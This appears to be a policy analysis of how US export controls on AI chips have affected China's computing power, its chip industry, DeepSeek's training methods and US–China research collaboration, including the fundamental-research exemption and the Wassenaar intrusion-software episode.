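Suppose the price of rare earths rises tenfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between rare earths and other inputs, is 0.5, a company's spending on rare earths relative to other inputs more than triples, so an invention that saves rare earths becomes more valuable. If σ is 2, the company switches to other inputs, its relative spending on rare earths falls by 90 percent, and it has less reason to invent ways to save them. Alfaro and colleagues estimate that σ is well below 1 in many industries. In their model, restrictions hurt other countries badly while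 technology stays the same, but innovation later offsets almost all of the loss.

Advanced AI chips are also hard to replace, so the study is some evidence that controls on them encourage innovation. But it mostly measures innovation by the companies that used the restricted metals. The closest equivalent in AI is a Chinese developer that learns to train a model with fewer chips, not a Chinese factory that learns to make them. A chip factory also needs equipment and memory that the United States and its allies also restrict, whereas carmakers looking for ways around rare earths could use all the world's other technology.

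A five-year delay could also do more lasting harm in AI than in carmaking, because each generation of AI chips is much faster than the last. A carmaker that needed five years to design a motor with fewer rare earths could still sell it.

### Slowed or strengthened?

The controls could have reduced China's total computing power and still have helped its chip industry grow. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have had ten units of computing power, nine from American chips and one from Chinese chips. With controls they might have six, three from each. China's total would be 40 percent lower, but its chip industry would be three times as large.

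The case that the controls slowed China is strongest for this total. High black-market prices and the large share of computing power from rented and smuggled chips are hard to explain if good substitutes are available. Enforcement was also weak for most of the period. If smugglers supplied as much as SemiAnalysis thinks, full enforcement would have slowed China more. But some of the scarcity in 2026 came from Beijing's limits on imports, and AI companies everywhere wanted more chips than they could get.

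The case that the controls built China's chip industry is stronger for the growth and direction of its production. Listed companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and SMIC was expected to increase its advanced capacity by more than three quarters between 2025 and 2027. The rare-earth study adds a reason to expect more innovation over time. However, the case lacks an estimate of how much the industry would have grown on subsidies alone, and projected capacity is a poor substitute for figures on finished chips.

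The controls had fairly likely slowed China up to late 2026, according to data on computing power in use, which are more direct than data on supplier relationships and future capacity. The computing power data are much weaker evidence about 2030. If Chinese companies solve the memory problem, the controls could look like the start of a competing industry.

There is little sign yet that Chinese buyers are locked in to Chinese chips. Many still go to great trouble to get Nvidia's. That could change as engineers gain experience with Huawei's software. Alfaro and colleagues cite research on carmakers that found path dependence in innovation, with a company's earlier inventions influencing which technology it developed next. Beijing's policy may be harder to reverse than buyers' preferences. The government has spent heavily on Chinese suppliers and has seen Washington block chip sales, license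 them and block them again within two years. A new American offer to sell would therefore give it little reason to depend on Nvidia.

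## What the controls have done to research

The effects of export controls on research are harder to measure than lost chip sales, because nobody keeps a record of projects that never started. American rules do not restrict most academic work. They affect AI research mainly by restricting chips, limiting who may see certain technical information, and marking some foreign universities as a risk.

### The exemption for fundamental research

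In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting military technology from universities. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences, which concluded that open scientific communication had contributed little to the Soviet Union's gains. The Reagan administration then adopted National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in 1985.

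The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. Such results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If a project needs protection, the agency funding it should classify it as secret, preferably before awarding the money. Unlike export classification, this kind of secrecy keeps information from most Americans as well as from foreigners.

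Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* described the directive as a welcome milestone in a debate that had begun in 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* was more skeptical and argued that the directive had a loophole. The directive does allow restrictions based on statutes, including export law, so researchers' protection in practice depends on BIS's regulations.

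Those regulations follow the directive closely. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology and software that result from fundamental research are outside export control if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. A sponsor may still check a manuscript for its own confidential information. Researchers may also send an unpublished manuscript to a foreign co-author or reviewer if they want the work to become public.

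The exemption has outlasted the Cold War, and Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes the directive as still current. This could be path dependence in favor of openness, since universities have organized their hiring and publishing around the exemption. But the exemption may also have lasted because many people still support the directive's main argument, that the free exchange of ideas makes American science strong.

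### Where the exemption stops for AI

The exemption covers information and software that a project produces, but not equipment, or controlled technology that somebody else supplies for the project.

| What a US laboratory wants to do | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Publish a training method and the model's weights | Outside export control |
| Send a draft paper to a Chinese co-author before publication | Outside export control |
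| Keep the weights secret for a commercial product | Subject to the rules, though not necessarily to a license |
| Show a Chinese doctoral student a chipmaker's confidential design for a chip in 3A090 | Probably needs a license, even if the student will publish the results |
| Ship an H200 to a Chinese university | Needs a license |

These rules give laboratories a reason to publish, but keeping model weights secret currently has few consequences under the published rules because BIS removed its entry for weights in November 2026. That could change if BIS creates a new entry.

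The old entry, 4E091, shows how such a control could affect research on other people's models. A laboratory that trained an open model further and kept the result private could lose the exemption for published weights. According to Perkins Coie, this happened if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the total, whichever was higher. If a company added 3 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 8 × 10²⁵, the total would be 11 × 10²⁵ and the limit 2.75 × 10²⁵, so the new model could be controlled. An academic group that adapted the same model with a thousandth of the company's additional computation would have stayed far below the limit.

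Controls on technology also affect hiring. Under the deemed export rule, BIS goes by a foreign employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. If an employee would need a license, the employer can apply for one, assign the person to other work or hire somebody else. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, 4E091 would have exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in favored countries, a phrase that seems to leave out interns and visiting researchers. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models had no such exemption at first.

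A laboratory can also lose the exemption by being too careful. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warns its staff that the exemption does not apply if they accept limits on publication or on the citizenship of team members. If a university agrees to a sponsor's request to keep Chinese students off a project, the research may become subject to the controls that the sponsor was trying to avoid.

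A change in classification can unintentionally bring academic work under export controls. COGR, an association of American research universities, pointed out that when Congress moved satellites to the munitions list, it included research satellites, their scientific instruments and related data. Mayer Brown describes a draft amendment that would have required universities to track scientists who had worked on dual-use list items with Pentagon money, even after they changed jobs, but Congress did not adopt it.

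### Intrusion software: a definition that covered researchers

The best-documented case of a control list affecting published research concerns computer security. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their shared list, mainly to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The definition covered software that was specially designed to escape a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that did at least one of the following:

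- extracted data from the device or changed data on it;
- changed the normal course of a program so that it would run instructions from outside.

The control applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to the software itself.

Security researchers objected that their work depends on the same technology used to develop intrusion software. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes an exploit, a small program that uses the flaw to run outside instructions. Explaining the exploit to a foreign software company could count as exporting the controlled technology. In May 2015, BIS proposed its version of the control, which would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. Google responded that it might need tens of thousands of licenses and that nobody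 should need one to report a bug.

The exemption for published work did not solve this, because researchers usually report a flaw privately so that the company can fix it before attackers learn about it. Posting the exploit online immediately would have reduced the researcher's legal risk but put everyone else in more danger.

In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest it had planned to hold in Tokyo that November, because it was difficult to get licenses in time. That year a student at Northumbria University in Britain left exploits out of a dissertation, partly because of the control and partly because of the university's ethics rules. These are two cases, and there is no reliable count of researchers who gave up a project or carried on as before. The contest returned to Tokyo in 2016 under a different company, Trend Micro, before governments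 had amended the definition. Hewlett-Packard's caution may therefore have mattered as much as the definition's wording.

BIS dropped its proposal after receiving more than 200 mostly critical comments, and the United States asked its partners to renegotiate. In December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the wording on products, replacing "operation" and "communication" with "command and control". BIS adopted the entry in October 2021, with a license exception for most ordinary security work.

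The category survived, but within four years governments corrected the part that fit research badly. Worries about spyware persisted, so the category's survival is weak evidence of path dependence. The delay in correcting it is somewhat better evidence, because the members had to agree on any change to the shared text.

### How DeepSeek adapted to the H800

The effect of chip controls on AI research is easiest to see at DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes unusually detailed accounts of its work. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made with slower chip-to-chip connections to comply with the 2022 rule. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on that cluster. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training cost $5.576 million, which excludes earlier research and experiments.

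Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, explain how the company dealt with the slower connections:

- **Splitting the model differently.** Tensor parallelism divides each layer's calculations among several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided it in training because it was inefficient over the H800's connections.
- **Limiting where data travels.** V3 is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its parts for each token. The parts chosen for one token could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek limited them to four, which halved the worst-case traffic between servers.
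- **Communicating while calculating.** Exchanging data took about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek scheduled the two at the same time, using up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data.
- **Using shorter numbers.** DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 16-bit ones. In tests on two smaller models, this changed the training error by less than 0.25 percent.

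Most of DeepSeek's savings came from needing fewer operations to train V3. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. Over V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, its lower figure implies that each chip ran at about 39 percent of its peak 16-bit speed, which is not exceptional.

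*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) independently reached a similar result. It used standard formulas to predict that V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, 10 percent less than DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore needed little computing power for reasons that researchers already understood.

### Did scarcity make Chinese models efficient?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that limits on hardware forced Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek's account supports this for some decisions, such as avoiding tensor parallelism because of the slower connections between its chips. Zhao and colleagues also write that the company designed a network for up to 16,384 chips but deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints".

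The connection is weaker for the other methods. Limiting each token to four servers would also help with unrestricted H100s, because traffic between servers is still slower than traffic within a server. H100s can also calculate with 8-bit numbers. Google researchers had published work on large mixtures of experts before the 2022 controls. DeepSeek's engineers had built an inexpensive computing cluster from A100s when Chinese companies could still buy them freely, and Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a continuation of that work.

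Efficiency also helps companies with plenty of chips, because a method that halves the computation needed for a model lets them train a better one on the same budget. Firms would therefore probably have looked for most of these savings without the controls, which influenced the details and perhaps the urgency of the search. DeepSeek's success does not show that the controls had no effect, since the same engineers might have trained a stronger model with 16,000 chips.

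Evidence from one company is not conclusive. A better test would compare Chinese and American research before and after 2022. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) begins to do this by using word lists to sort papers into efficiency topics, such as saving memory or reducing the cost of training. But the lists are broad enough to include "low-latency", a goal for any company that wants to respond to customers quickly, so a rise in such papers would not by itself be evidence of scarcity.

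Some researchers name the controls as a motive. *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested whether a discarded cryptocurrency mining card could run AI models, partly to relieve shortages in China. This is good evidence of one project's motive, but it covers a single type of card and doesn't show how common such work is.

### Which chips Chinese laboratories use

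The controls could also push researchers toward Chinese hardware, but there was little sign of that in the controls' first two years. Developers used Western chips to train more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024.

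More recent evidence is harder to interpret because many developers do not name their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined 3,876 leading models from around the world. It found signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of them and no information for at least 40 percent. Among the notable laboratories, only Zhipu AI had documented training on Huawei's chips, though others may have used them without saying so.

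A model that runs well on Huawei's chips may still have been trained on Nvidia's. In January 2026, IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* repeated reports that DeepSeek had tried Huawei's chips for its next model, found them inadequate and used Nvidia's for at least part of the training. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* recounts that when DeepSeek released a preview of V4 that April, it said it had optimized the model for Huawei's systems. The delivery company Meituan goes further, claiming to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

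Few laboratories could follow Meituan soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

The controls may have made their own effects harder to study. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that Chinese owners became more secretive to avoid American attention, especially if they had smuggled chips. Its data cover only 10 to 20 percent of China's AI computing power, though that share did not fall after the controls began.

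### Collaboration with Chinese scientists

BIS allows American scientists to write papers with colleagues at universities on the Entity List, as long as they exchange only information that is not export-controlled. A listing can still make both sides cautious. Several other policies and the pandemic also discouraged collaboration in the same years.

| Policy | What it did | Export control? |
|---|---|---|
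| Entity List | Required licenses for controlled goods, software and technology going to listed universities | Yes |
| China Initiative, 2018–2022 | The Justice Department prosecuted suspected spies and scientists accused of hiding ties to China | No |
| Grant investigations, from 2018 | The National Institutes of Health and other agencies looked for undisclosed foreign funding and jobs | No |
| Visa proclamation, 2020 | President Trump barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with alleged links to military programs | No |

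*Scientific collaboration between China and US* (2025), the most direct study of listed universities, covers 361,573 publications from seven Chinese universities with close ties to the defense industry. Preliminary results indicate that after the listings the universities worked less with American institutions and more with Chinese and other foreign ones. Comparing American partners with partners elsewhere rules out a general decline in foreign work as the explanation, but the China Initiative or visa refusals could still explain the drop, because they also affected work with Americans in particular. BIS listed two of the universities in 2001 and the other five in 2020, so comparing the two groups might help isolate the effect of a listing.

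National figures are even harder to interpret. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found that joint papers by Chinese and American scientists fell sharply in 2021. By then the pandemic had stopped most travel, and the United States had cut visas for Chinese students to about a tenth of their earlier number. The study attributes most of the decline to fewer Chinese and Chinese-American scholars in the United States working with colleagues in China, but says this needs more research.

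Caroline Wagner's *The Securitization of Science* (2026) tracks Chinese publications in the Scopus database. The share with a foreign co-author fell from about 23 percent in 2018 to about 18 percent in 2025. But total output more than doubled, from 604,000 to 1.31 million papers, so the number with foreign co-authors still rose, from roughly 140,000 to 230,000. (The paper gives the growth in total output as 54 percent, which does not match these figures.) The share fell mostly because China published much more on its own.

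*Security crackdowns on science collaboration backfired in a surprising way* (Wagner, 2026), a summary of the 27-field study, reports that the international share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in sensitive fields such as physics and materials science, but by 8 to 24 points in nursing and dentistry. If export controls were the main cause, sensitive fields should have lost more. Wagner thinks scientists at the research frontier kept collaborating and described their work differently. There could still have been large losses in a few controlled specialties within these broad fields.

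Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the China Initiative by comparing 23,662 Chinese researchers who had depended on American co-authors with 17,858 who had depended on European ones. The quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell after 2018. But their ties to Americans also exposed them to export controls and visa rules, so the comparison measures the combined effect of these policies better than the effect of any one of them.

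The same difficulty affects research on where scientists choose to live. The 2024 version of *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues) studies overall political tension between the United States and China. It estimates that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral program, and those who did enroll became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. The 2020 visa proclamation and the 2022 chip controls came later, so neither can explain the change.

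For companies, there is better evidence about the Entity List, though the results conflict. *China US Decoupling* compared Chinese companies' patents before and after they were added to the list, which included 3 Chinese firms in 2010 and 345 in 2022. Once listed, companies filed fewer and less influential patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. That sample is small, and chip companies may have received extra government money that other listed firms did not. Patents are also a poor guide to AI research, much of which appears in papers and code.

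### When export lists become grant rules

The Entity List may soon affect research more directly than BIS's own rules do. In July 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* reported that NSF planned to bar the projects it funds from working with organizations on the Entity List and several other government lists, starting in fiscal year 2027. The newspaper, which the Chinese government owns, strongly opposes the plan. The Pentagon has a similar rule based on its own list. Since the start of fiscal 2026, it has been unable to fund fundamental research involving a listed institution, according to Kharon, which sells data on such risks.

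NSF's plan would use a list drawn up earlier for export licensing to decide who may take part in research that export law does not restrict, including work on subjects with no military use. This looks like path dependence, because an agency can adopt an existing list of risky institutions instead of judging each project. But NSF may also share BIS's view that the listed institutions pass knowledge to the Chinese military, in which case the list suits its purpose.

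The plan would also make an outdated listing more harmful. A university would remain cut off from NSF-funded projects until every agency with a vote agreed to remove it from the list, even if it planned to publish every paper.
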